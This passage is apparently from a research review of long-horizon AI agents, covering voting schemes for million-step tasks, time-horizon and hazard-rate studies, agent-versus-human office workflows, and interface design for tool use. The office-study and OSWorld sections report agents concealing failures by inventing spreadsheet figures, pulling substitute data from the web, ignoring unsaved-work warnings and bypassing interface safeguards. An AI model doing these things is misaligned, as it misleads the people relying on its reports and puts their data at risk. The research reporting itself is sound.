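In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks into the smallest possible steps and checked every one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks but fail almost every time with more.

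In the new system, each call to the model produces a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the disks' current position and the previous move. The model answers with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. No call receives the rest of the game's history, so earlier reasoning can't distract the model.

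Small steps alone would not be enough, because at 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. The system therefore generates several answers for each move and accepts the first to get *k* more votes than any other.

The effect of this rule is easy to work out if there are only two possible answers, a right one with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead, and swap all its right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so the same number gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. The chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore

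**error per step = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)**

When *p* = 0.99, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 99, so each extra vote in the required lead divides the chance of error by about 99.

| Required lead, *k* | Error per move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes only about one more call per move. By the same reasoning, a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Having more than two possible answers usually helps, because wrong votes are then split among several answers.

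Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It got roughly one in 1,000 ordinary answers wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough, and the system completed all the moves without an error.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. Before the full run, the researchers tested this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it was never wrong both times on the same move. In the full run, however, a few moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. A single move can ruin the whole run if the model gets it right only 40% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three would then pick the right one in just 23% of cases, and requiring a larger lead would lower that percentage.

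The researchers reduced such shared errors by discarding suspicious answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers also tended to come from confused reasoning. Discarding them hardly changed the average error, but it greatly reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

The obvious objection is that the researchers had already solved the hard part of the problem. They knew how to divide the task into moves, supplied the strategy, and knew what information each call would need. Few tasks come with all of this, and anyone who had it for the Tower of Hanoi could write a short program to solve it instead.

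Meyerson and colleagues reply that they left out planning on purpose, to test execution alone. The strategy is also the one that models suggest most often when they aren't given one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they let models propose ways to divide the problem and vote on the proposals, and they call the results promising. They admit that some important problems may have no division into such small steps, or none that anyone can find in a reasonable time.

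This reply only partly answers the objection. The experiment shows that voting can make a long sequence of steps reliable when each step has one recognisable right answer. In most office work, the smallest step is hard to identify, and two good answers may differ in wording, so counting identical votes would not work.

### What small steps cost

Meyerson and colleagues also derived how the cost depends on the number of moves per call. Long answers seldom match exactly, so voting on them takes many more attempts. By their formula, at 99% accuracy, making 1,000 moves per call costs more than 10,000 times as much as making one. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that majority voting on whole answers with many steps helped only a little.

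That formula counts only the moves in each call, but the model also has to read its instructions every time. The Hanoi system made more than three million calls, each of which included the rules and the strategy, whereas a person who works through the puzzle alone reads the rules once.

A simple calculation, which extends the bookkeeping from the beginning of the report, shows how these costs balance. Let *m* be the number of steps between two checks, *c* the cost of doing one step, and *F* the fixed cost of each handover, which includes reading the instructions and passing on the result. Suppose that the check is free and always finds an error, and that the executor then repeats the whole block of *m* steps. The block succeeds with probability pᵐ, so it takes 1/pᵐ attempts on average, and

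**cost per finished step = (F + c × m) / (m × pᵐ)**

In this invented example, a handover costs as much as 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost per finished step at 99% accuracy | Cost per finished step at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 21.8 | 1.4 |

At 99% accuracy, dividing a task into blocks of about 36 steps takes the least work, and handing over after every step takes almost as much work as using blocks of 300. At 99.9%, the best block has about 130 steps. Blocks should therefore get larger as the executor becomes more reliable and smaller as handovers take less work. A person and a model can differ in both reliability and handover work, so they may need checks at different points even if they follow the same plan. A careful bookkeeper might work for an hour between checks, while a model that reads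 a page of instructions in seconds might do better with a check every few minutes.

Handovers can also lose information. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on tasks such as keeping account balances up to date. The models received one instruction at a time, with either the full history or a shortened history and a summary of the current state. The instructions and the number of turns were the same in both versions. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about half with the shortened one.

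This seems to contradict the Hanoi experiment, where models did well with no history, probably because the position of the disks contains everything the next move depends on. Few tasks have such a complete and compact summary. A programmer who takes over half-finished code, for example, also needs to know which solutions a colleague has already tried and why they failed. If nobody can write down everything the next step needs, a larger step is often safer.

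Mittal's paper warrants some caution because it predicts 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, although 0.61 to the power of eight is only about 2%. Its comparison of full and shortened histories does not depend on that calculation.

### The time a task takes a person

Despite the differences between people and models described so far, the best-known measure of AI progress suggests that human experience does help predict which tasks a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, introduced this measure, called the *50% time horizon*. It is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

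METR's current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR timed professionals on them, typically with about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. Agents tried the same tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to their success rate by task length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models with a method that also estimates how hard each task is for AI systems. Across all the tasks, the time people need predicts this difficulty well, so people and agents evidently find many of the same software tasks hard or easy, even if they work through them differently.

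This result is easier to obtain because the tasks take people anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Within a narrower range, the relation can nearly disappear. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The low correlations on exam questions in the previous section fit this pattern, because those questions take students similar amounts of time.

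The human times are also less reliable than they look, because METR could not obtain usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Outside software, the relation between human time and AI success can be weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite low correlations for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically relevant work. Within software, METR's researchers noticed that agents struggle in "messier" settings, where they get no clear feedback or have to look for information that nobody has pointed out.

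The measure is also running out of long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian say the public series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success then falls like the radioactivity of a substance with a fixed half-life:

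**chance of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/h)**

Here *h* is the half-life, which equals the 50% horizon. This is the formula pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

The half-life model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, although it implies that the 80% horizons should be about three times shorter than the 50% horizons, and they were four to six times shorter. People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes,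 but he also pointed out that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his claim that agents fail at a constant rate, after a new analysis with a more flexible curve. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. He adds that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give answers that differ by a factor of 20.

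This conclusion may come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest. It then completes 61% of 20-minute tasks. If its failure rate were the same on all tasks, it would complete 38% of 40-minute tasks (61% squared), but it completes 51% because it still does well on the easy half. Its failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

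*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't separate these two explanations and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within a task, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is exactly as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once. If agents complete one-hour tasks twice in a row more often than they complete similar two-hour tasks, the failure rate probably rises within a task.

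Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the rate falls. In the older release, the results for all five leading models were evidence against a level or falling rate. In the newer release, the results depended on which tasks Zhao included, and for tasks with properly measured human times they were inconclusive for all ten leading models. The test also assumes that one-hour and two-hour tasks are equally difficult apart from their length, which the data can't confirm. Mittal measured accuracy on individual steps and found that it dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, but part of that drop may come from errors carried over from earlier steps.

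This dispute affects how large the steps should be. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues against dividing a long plan among several agents, because each new agent would start again at the high failure rate of the early minutes. That follows only if the rate falls as an agent works through a task. If the rate rises because errors and irrelevant text accumulate, a fresh start with a good summary should help. If the rate only appears to fall because tasks differ in difficulty, the early failures are mostly on hard tasks, and a new agent that takes over an easy one should not be especially likely to fail.

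Repeated runs also show that a time horizon is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at a particular task. If an agent with a two-hour horizon had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, four attempts at one task would usually produce a mix of successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with the 60% or so expected from METR's type of curve. Such an agent can do some two-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and knowing how long a task takes a person is not enough to tell them apart.

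## How agents and people carry out the same computer work

How long a person needs for a task helps predict whether an agent can do it, but not how the agent will do it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 48 people and four AI agents working on the same 16 office tasks. Agents and people mostly followed the same steps in the same order, but within a step, people usually clicked through graphical software, while agents wrote programs.

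### Turning recordings into steps

The tasks required data analysis, engineering, computation, writing or design, and included checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a logo. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, estimate that 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 American occupations that use computers involve these five skills. They left out communication and decision-making, so the study covers work that produces a file, a web page or a running program.

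Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task and could use any software, including AI tools. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent designed mainly for programming. One version ran on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent attempted every task. In total, there were 64 recordings of agents and 48 of people.

The raw recordings were hard to compare because each of a person's keystrokes counted as a separate action, whereas an agent could type a whole file in one action. People averaged 5,831 mouse and keyboard actions per recording. Merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls reduced that average to 981, still far more than the agents' average of 34.

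The researchers therefore grouped the actions into steps. Software first cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, as when a worker switched from a browser to a code editor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then joined neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose and described each step's sub-goal. For instance, it combined widening columns, making a header bold and adding borders into the single step of formatting the data sheet. The model also grouped small steps under larger ones, so the researchers could compare two recordings at a coarse or a fine level.

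For each comparison, the same model paired up the steps of two recordings and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand. They then calculated two percentages:

**matching steps = steps with a counterpart / all steps in both recordings**

**order preservation = matched steps that keep their order / all matched steps**

Suppose a person cleans some data, analyses it, makes slides and checks them, while an agent installs software, cleans the data, analyses it and makes slides. Three steps appear in both workflows, in the same order, so six of the eight steps (75%) match.

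### The same steps with different tools

Wang and colleagues report that 83.0% of steps matched between people and agents, and that 99.8% of the matched steps were in the same order. The 83.0% equals the average of their results for the five skills. Across all pairs of a person and an agent, 74.6% of steps matched. When they paired agents that reached the end of the task with people who worked without AI, the share was 84.4%, close to the 83.5% for pairs of people.

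Agreement was highest in engineering (90.0%) and lowest in design (72.1%). The design figure did not differ significantly from 50%, which the researchers treat as chance. When designing, people browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas, while agents mostly set up the software and wrote code for a web page.

Agents used code in 93.8% of cases, even to make slides and graphics. In one task that involved analysing data and presenting the results, people used spreadsheets or notebooks for the analysis and PowerPoint or an AI slide maker for the presentation. The agents did nearly everything in Python and on the command line, where a user types commands instead of clicking. In some of the exceptions, an OpenHands agent got stuck looking for its files and never reached the part it would probably have programmed.

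The researchers then compared steps one level further down, where agents' steps matched those of people who wrote programs 34.9% of the time and those of people who did not 7.1% of the time. The first figure is an average across four agents. OpenHands with GPT-4o reached 60.0%, while the other three reached between 20.0% and 30.0%, so most agents had little in common even with programmers. The agents also differed from one another. To make a company's web page, one drew an image with Python commands, another wrote HTML, and a third used an image generator.

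Wang and colleagues find the habit understandable in fields where models have trained on a lot of code, and suggest that models may also be better at editing a picture as code than by moving its parts on a screen. Another reason, as in the invoice example at the beginning of the report, is that an agent can write a script far faster than a person who has to learn how.

### How much the labels inflate the agreement

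One model named the steps and proposed the matches, so a vague or generous label could make two different pieces of work look alike. In one case the paper describes, an agent made up five spreadsheet entries, but the label for that step repeated the user's instructions and described a script that extracted data from five receipts. That label would match the step of a person who had actually read the receipts.

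Wang and colleagues checked the labels using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged that the sub-goal fitted the actions in 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agents' steps. People who reviewed these judgements largely agreed. But under the prompt for this check, a step passed as long as its actions attempted to make progress towards the goal. The 83.0% is therefore better evidence that agents *attempt* the same steps as people than that they complete them.

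The tasks themselves also lead workers to take the same steps. If the instructions are to clean, analyse and then present data, nearly everyone will do these things, and the analysis has to come before the presentation. Agreement might be lower on tasks with a looser order, such as planning a marketing campaign, and the results for design suggest this.

This objection applies less to the comparison of finer steps, because generous labels should raise both figures, 34.9% and 7.1%. That comparison could still mislead, because people may have written programs mostly on tasks that suit programming, where agents would resemble them anyway. The finding that agents prefer code does not depend on matching their work to people's, since it comes directly from the tools the agents used.

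### Faster, cheaper and often wrong

People did much better work than the agents. The paper reports that the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and its results table shows roughly the same gap.

| Skill | People | Average agent | Best agent for that skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Computation | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% |
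| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| All tasks | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% |

The low score in engineering is surprising for agents that write so much code. Wang and colleagues explain that, besides programming, these tasks required agents to configure a computer, start servers and log in to websites. Each skill has only two to four tasks, so one such obstacle can change a score a lot.

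On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time than people. People charged $24.79 per task on average, compared with $0.94 for OpenHands with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, savings of 96.2% and 90.4%. These savings leave out the cost of failures. If a person redid the half of the work that the Claude version got wrong, the average cost would rise to about $15 per task, even if finding the errors took no time.

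Telling failed runs from successful ones could take a lot of time, because some agents concealed their failures. One had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. It couldn't read the bills, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers without saying so. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. With public reports this may only waste time, but with a company's private files the agent could use the wrong data. Wrong calculations, which affected 37.5% of the data analysis runs, were also difficult to detect.

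People checked their work as they went, particularly when a program had produced it. A person who edits a spreadsheet by hand sees every change and so needs fewer separate checks. People also returned to the instructions more often than agents did, perhaps because they could not keep all the details in mind. They sometimes did more than the task required. For example, when designing a web page, two out of three people made it work on phones and tablets too, while every agent designed it for laptops only.

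### Which steps suit a program

Wang and colleagues propose deciding who should do a step by how easily a program can do it. A *readily programmable* step, such as cleaning a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows, has a reliable solution in code, and they would give it to an agent. A *half programmable* step can be done in code, but only indirectly, without the tools people use. For example, an agent asked for a Word document may write plain text with simple formatting marks and then convert it. The researchers leave open whether agents should get better programming tools for such steps or learn to work more like people.

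A *less programmable* step depends on seeing, and no program does it reliably. The paper's example is reading photographed bills. One person tried to write a program for this, got poor results from the text recognition software and gave up. For now, people do such steps better, in this case by looking at the bills and typing the numbers.

A small demonstration shows how to divide a task this way. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. When a person found the files and handed them over, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. The handover was easy because it came between two steps that both workers had in common. A handover mid-analysis would have required a person who works in a spreadsheet to pick up a half-written program.

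The researchers also gave agents people's recorded steps as an example. This helped with the bills. The agent opened them one by one, read the data from each and this time combined it correctly in a spreadsheet. The human steps made no difference on the task where Manus could not find its files, probably because the agent already knew what to do but couldn't do it. These are single cases, so they suggest where human examples may help but don't show how often they do.

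The boundaries between the three levels also move as models and tools improve, because a step's level depends as much on the available tools as on the step itself. A step that no program could do reliably in 2025 may become easy once a model can read photographed bills.

### What AI tools did to people's own steps

People used AI in about a quarter of the human recordings. Three-quarters of these people used it for *augmentation*, giving it one step, such as finding ideas for a logo. They worked 24.3% faster than people without AI and kept mostly to the same steps. The rest used it for *automation*, giving it the whole task, and were 17.7% slower than people without AI. Their work changed from making things to reviewing and correcting what the AI had made, and only 40.3% of their steps matched those of people without AI.

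The slowdown is based on about three recordings. The workers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues note that those who automated tended to have less expertise in the task, so they might have been slower anyway.

### Working with screens in 2026

All four agents date from 2025, and models have since become much better at using a mouse and keyboard. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the original OSWorld, a set of short desktop tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 harder everyday and professional tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The best agent on it was Claude Opus 4.8, which completed only 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

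Most of this gap arose because agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their results, rather than because they clicked in the wrong place. Two kinds of screen work remained difficult. The first is time-sensitive work, such as clicking a moving pop-up, which changes position while the agent looks at a screenshot and decides where to click. The second is judging a result by eye, as in video editing or technical drawing. Of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for agents and 44.4% were hard, based on the average score of five models.

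Newer models do not all prefer code as strongly as the agents of 2025. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct requests to software and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on such work and 37% on the screen. Both styles can go wrong. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. Each model ran each task only once, so these results describe the models' habits but do not show which habit works better.

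Agents that avoid the visible interface can also bypass safeguards meant for people. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 avoided the interface in about a third of the tasks, for instance by reading a web page's internal data. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about unsaved documents.

The tests date from June 2026 and do not include the newest models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes the later GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in computer use, but this is the company's own claim.

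### Screens against commands

If agents are better at writing text than at using a mouse, a text interface should improve their results. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GUI vs. CLI* on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. One group of agents could only use the screen, and the other could only use a set of ready-made commands for each application. Both groups had the same goals, files and final checks.

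Screen agents did better at first. The best one, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command agent, a version of Codex running on the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The main problem was that the set of commands was incomplete and could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After the researchers added the missing commands, the command agents' success rate rose to 69.3%. The researchers used the final checks to find out what was missing, so this is the most that better commands could achieve, and ordinary users should expect less.

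The results also depended on the kind of work. With the original commands, the screen agent did far better on websites (88.2% against 35.3%) and presentations (78.1% against 46.9%). The command agent did better on three-dimensional design (67.3% against 46.9%), where commands can directly set the exact properties of objects. A screen also gives information that a command may leave out. When a person adds an object in a drawing program, the program gives it a default name, but a command agent may have to know the naming rule.

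The experiment did not let agents write their own programs, although the agents in the study by Wang and colleagues mostly worked that way. *OpenComputer* (2026) allowed this in a comparison on 343 tasks. The screen agents still passed more tasks, but the programming agent was much faster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task when it used programs and commands, compared with 622 seconds when it used the screen.

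Agents that use commands did best on tasks that involve many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks chosen because commands should suit them. Every command agent beat every screen agent and needed about half as many actions. The gap was largest on tasks that required finding totals or top results in a long list (roughly 52 percentage points) and on tasks that required filtering a list by several conditions (roughly 41 points). A screen agent has to scroll through such a list, much as a person does.

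Much software offers no commands. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that 60% to 80% of company workflows can be reached only through a graphical interface. It adds that a greyed-out button or a coloured warning can help an agent recover from an error, and that text interfaces often lack such signs. Some harnesses therefore offer both kinds of interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets an agent click and type in desktop applications and run commands on the same computer.

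### Interfaces built for models

Developers can also change the text interface to suit the model. SWE-agent, a programming agent from 2024, gave its model what its designers called an *agent-computer interface*. An ordinary command can fill the context window with an entire file, so SWE-agent displayed about 100 lines at a time. It also kept search results short, and its editor rejected changes with syntax errors, which gave the model immediate feedback. Coloured text and scroll bars give human programmers similar help, but they are no use to a model that reads plain text.

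Instead of clicking through a website, an agent can use an *application programming interface*, or API, a set of requests that one program accepts from another. Song and colleagues proposed this for web agents in *Beyond Browsing* (2024). For example, an agent can get a list of all of a shop's orders from March with a single request, without opening the shop's website, typing in a search box and reading the page.

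Even with an API, agents usually make one tool call after another, each in a fixed format called JSON. CodeAct, also from 2024, let the model write a short program instead. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised success by up to 20% on tasks with several tools and took 30% fewer turns (model responses). The benefit came mainly from tasks with many independent calls or with calls that built on one another.

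Developers now call this method *programmatic tool calling*. *ProgAgent* (2026) contrasts it with direct calls, where every result enters the context window and stays there. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that runs in an isolated environment, calls the tools and keeps their results in the program's memory. Only what the program prints returns to the model. OpenAI offers the method, and Anthropic presents its own version in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*.

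### One task done in three ways

Suppose an agent has to find which of 20 employees worked more than 45 hours in any week of March. Each attendance record takes up 1,000 tokens, and each screenshot 1,500. (These numbers are invented.)

Using the screen, the agent opens an employee's record, scrolls down and returns to the list. That makes three actions and three screenshots per employee, 60 in all, and one more turn for the answer. With direct tool calls, the agent requests the 20 records one at a time and then answers, which takes 21 turns. It could also request all the records at once and answer in the second turn. With programmatic tool calling, it writes something like this:

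```
for person in staff:
    record = get_record(person, "March")
    if max(record["weekly_hours"]) > 45:
        print(person)
```

The program fetches each record, finds the longest week and prints the employee's name if that week exceeds 45 hours. The model receives only a few names, about 50 tokens, and writes its answer in the second turn.

The number of turns matters because the model processes its whole context again in each one. If *n* results of *r* tokens arrive one at a time, the model processes none of them in the first turn, one in the second, two in the third, and so on. Altogether it processes

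**r × (1 + 2 + … + n) = r × n × (n + 1) / 2 tokens**

| Way of working | Turns | Tokens returned | Tokens processed over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 61 | 90,000 | 2,745,000 |
| Direct calls, one at a time | 21 | 20,000 | 210,000 |
| Direct calls, all at once | 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| One program | 2 | 50 | 50 |

The table leaves out the instructions and the model's own writing. Providers can store text a model has already processed, which makes it cheaper to process again, but the text still takes up space in the context window. For 40 employees, making direct calls one at a time would almost quadruple the amount processed, to 820,000 tokens, while the program would stay the same apart from any extra names.

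A person who can't program would probably choose the first way, and would also see how much was left to do on each of the 20 visits to the list. For the agent, the visits only add text. An agent that uses the screen can often wait less by sending several clicks together. In *OSWorld 2.0*, this cut the average number of turns for Claude Opus 4.8 from 190.5 to 103 and raised the share of completed tasks from 18.5% to 20.6%. The increase is only about two tasks out of 108, so the saving in turns is much clearer than the gain in success.

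### When one program is the worse choice

An interface that suits one model can be a bad choice for another, even from the same company. Patel and colleagues compared programs with direct calls in 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 309 tasks from a standard test of tool use. Programs did as well or better in 11 of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 72.2% with direct calls to 82.8% with programs. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 percentage points, because they wrote the code for a line break as visible characters and their programs would not run.

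Programs had the clearest advantage on long tasks. In chains of at least 12 calls, each dependent on the one before, they were 18.8 percentage points more accurate. When a task required more than about 70 separate calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave some out, but with a program it made all 100. Few of the test tasks were this long. The tools were stand-ins that recorded each request without returning real data, so a model had to work out the intermediate values of a chain itself. The experiment therefore shows whether models can write the right calls, but offers little evidence about how well they handle the results.

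Using the program in the attendance example can also cause the model to miss details in the records. If a record notes that an employee's extra hours were a clerical error, a model that reads the record may notice, but the program will print the employee's name regardless. *OSWorld 2.0* found a similar weakness in GPT-5.5, which did well on tasks with orderly data but worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen during the work.

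The agent also has to plan further ahead. OpenAI's guide *Programmatic Tool Calling* explains that a running program cannot search for new tools, so the model has to load every tool it will need before the program starts. The program can, however, pause until somebody approves a particular call. The guide advises developers who allow both methods to assign each to a stage of the work. In the attendance example, a program could collect the names, and the model could then read those few records in full before writing to anyone's manager.

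## Whether a plan that helps a person also helps a model

In the office study, people and agents took many of the same steps, but each worker chose how to do the task, so the study did not test whether the same written plan helps both. A company that has tried two versions of a procedure on its staff might want to give the better one to an agent as well. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) used short mathematics and trivia questions to test whether the plan that helps people more also helps an agent more. It did in 60% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

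### The Planorama experiment

The researchers collected 150 arithmetic word problems and 150 trivia questions that require several facts. They kept only questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got wrong without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans. The researchers told the model to make the plans differ in strategy, detail or number of steps, and not to give away any answers. Most plans had two or three steps. For example, if the question is where the first tsar was born, the first step might be to find out who he was.

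The 126 participants worked on a website called Planorama. Two-thirds of them first saw both plans and chose the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately. The site then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. It showed the plan one step at a time, next to a calculator for mathematics or a web search for trivia. People had three minutes per question, and the researchers recorded whether their first answer was right and how long they took. This produced 5,584 preference judgements and 4,388 plan executions, roughly eight for each plan.

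An agent built on GPT-4o carried out the same plans in three runs. Like the people, it received one step at a time. Its tools were similar, but its search returned only the first paragraph of a page and a few matching sentences, while people could read the whole page.

Both people and the agent usually did better with a plan than without one, but this comparison is weak. People who worked without a model's plan had chosen to write their own. Without a plan, GPT-4o had to answer with no tools or written reasoning, and the researchers had picked the questions because it got them wrong. Comparing two plans for the same question avoids these problems.

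### Separating the plan from the solver

Nobody could usefully answer the same question twice, so different people tried the two plans, and one plan might get the stronger group by luck. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, corrects for this. It uses everybody's answers to estimate a skill for each person and a difficulty for each test item. In this experiment, an item is a question together with one of its plans. The formula is

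**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))**

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak solvers. A person whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

In an invented example, γ is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and plan B has a difficulty of −0.5. If people with a skill of 1 happen to get plan A, 62% of them succeed. If people with a skill of −1 get plan B, 38% succeed. Plan A has the higher success rate, but only because more skilled people used it. A person with a skill of 0 would succeed 38% of the time with plan A and 62% with plan B. The method can correct for the difference in skill because the same people also answered other questions, which show how skilled they are.

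Balepur and colleagues also used time. Their model uses the same skill and difficulty to predict how long each correct answer takes, so a plan counts as easier if it leads to more correct answers or faster ones. The question also affects the difficulty, but equally for both plans. They call the plan with the lower difficulty more helpful.

### How often the same plan won

The table shows how often each way of picking a plan found the more helpful one. A tie counts as half.

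| Basis for picking a plan | Helped people more: mathematics | Helped people more: trivia | Helped the agent more: mathematics | Helped the agent more: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's results | – | – | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The agent's results | 57.3% | 62.7% | – | – |
| People's preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o's preferences | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% |

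With 150 pairs of plans, guessing would give between about 42% and 58% agreement 95% of the time. The 57.3% for mathematics could therefore be luck, but the 62.7% for trivia probably isn't. Across both subjects, people and the agent agreed on 180 of 300 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Balepur and colleagues call all these figures near random. That is fair for choosing between two particular plans, but an agent's results do carry some information about what helps people.

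People's preferences were no better than guessing, within the margin of error, at predicting which plan would work better for most people. When plans were assigned at random, people mostly did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. This suggests that they weren't choosing plans that suited them but not the majority.

The *reward models* gave the most surprising results. These models are trained, mostly on people's preferences, to score how helpful a response is, and developers use their scores to train language models. All six picked the plan that helped the agent less than half the time. They also agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of the pairs, so their low scores are closer to one finding than to six. The prompt asked for a plan to help "me", so the reward models were not judging what would suit an agent. Still, a developer using one of them to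 choose between plans for this agent would have got better results by choosing the plans it rejected.

In trivia, a preference for long plans may explain part of this. Models that judged the plans, including GPT-4o, tended to favour plans with more steps, but the agent did better with fewer. The researchers found no such pattern in mathematics, so something else must explain the low scores there.

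### Why people chose the less helpful plan

People preferred short plans, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Short plans did help in trivia, and the number of steps had almost the same effect on people as on the agent. This may be why people and the agent agreed more often on trivia than on mathematics. In mathematics, length, wording and readability did not predict which plan would help people or the agent.

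The researchers also read all 129 pairs where most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Most people preferred a plan that used a single search. When one person tried this, the search engine led to an irrelevant page about a competition called Super Smash. The other plan split the search into two smaller ones, and everyone who used it answered correctly. The problem would have been hard to foresee without trying the search.

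Another question was about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games. In each game, she made four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. How many three-point shots did she average per game?

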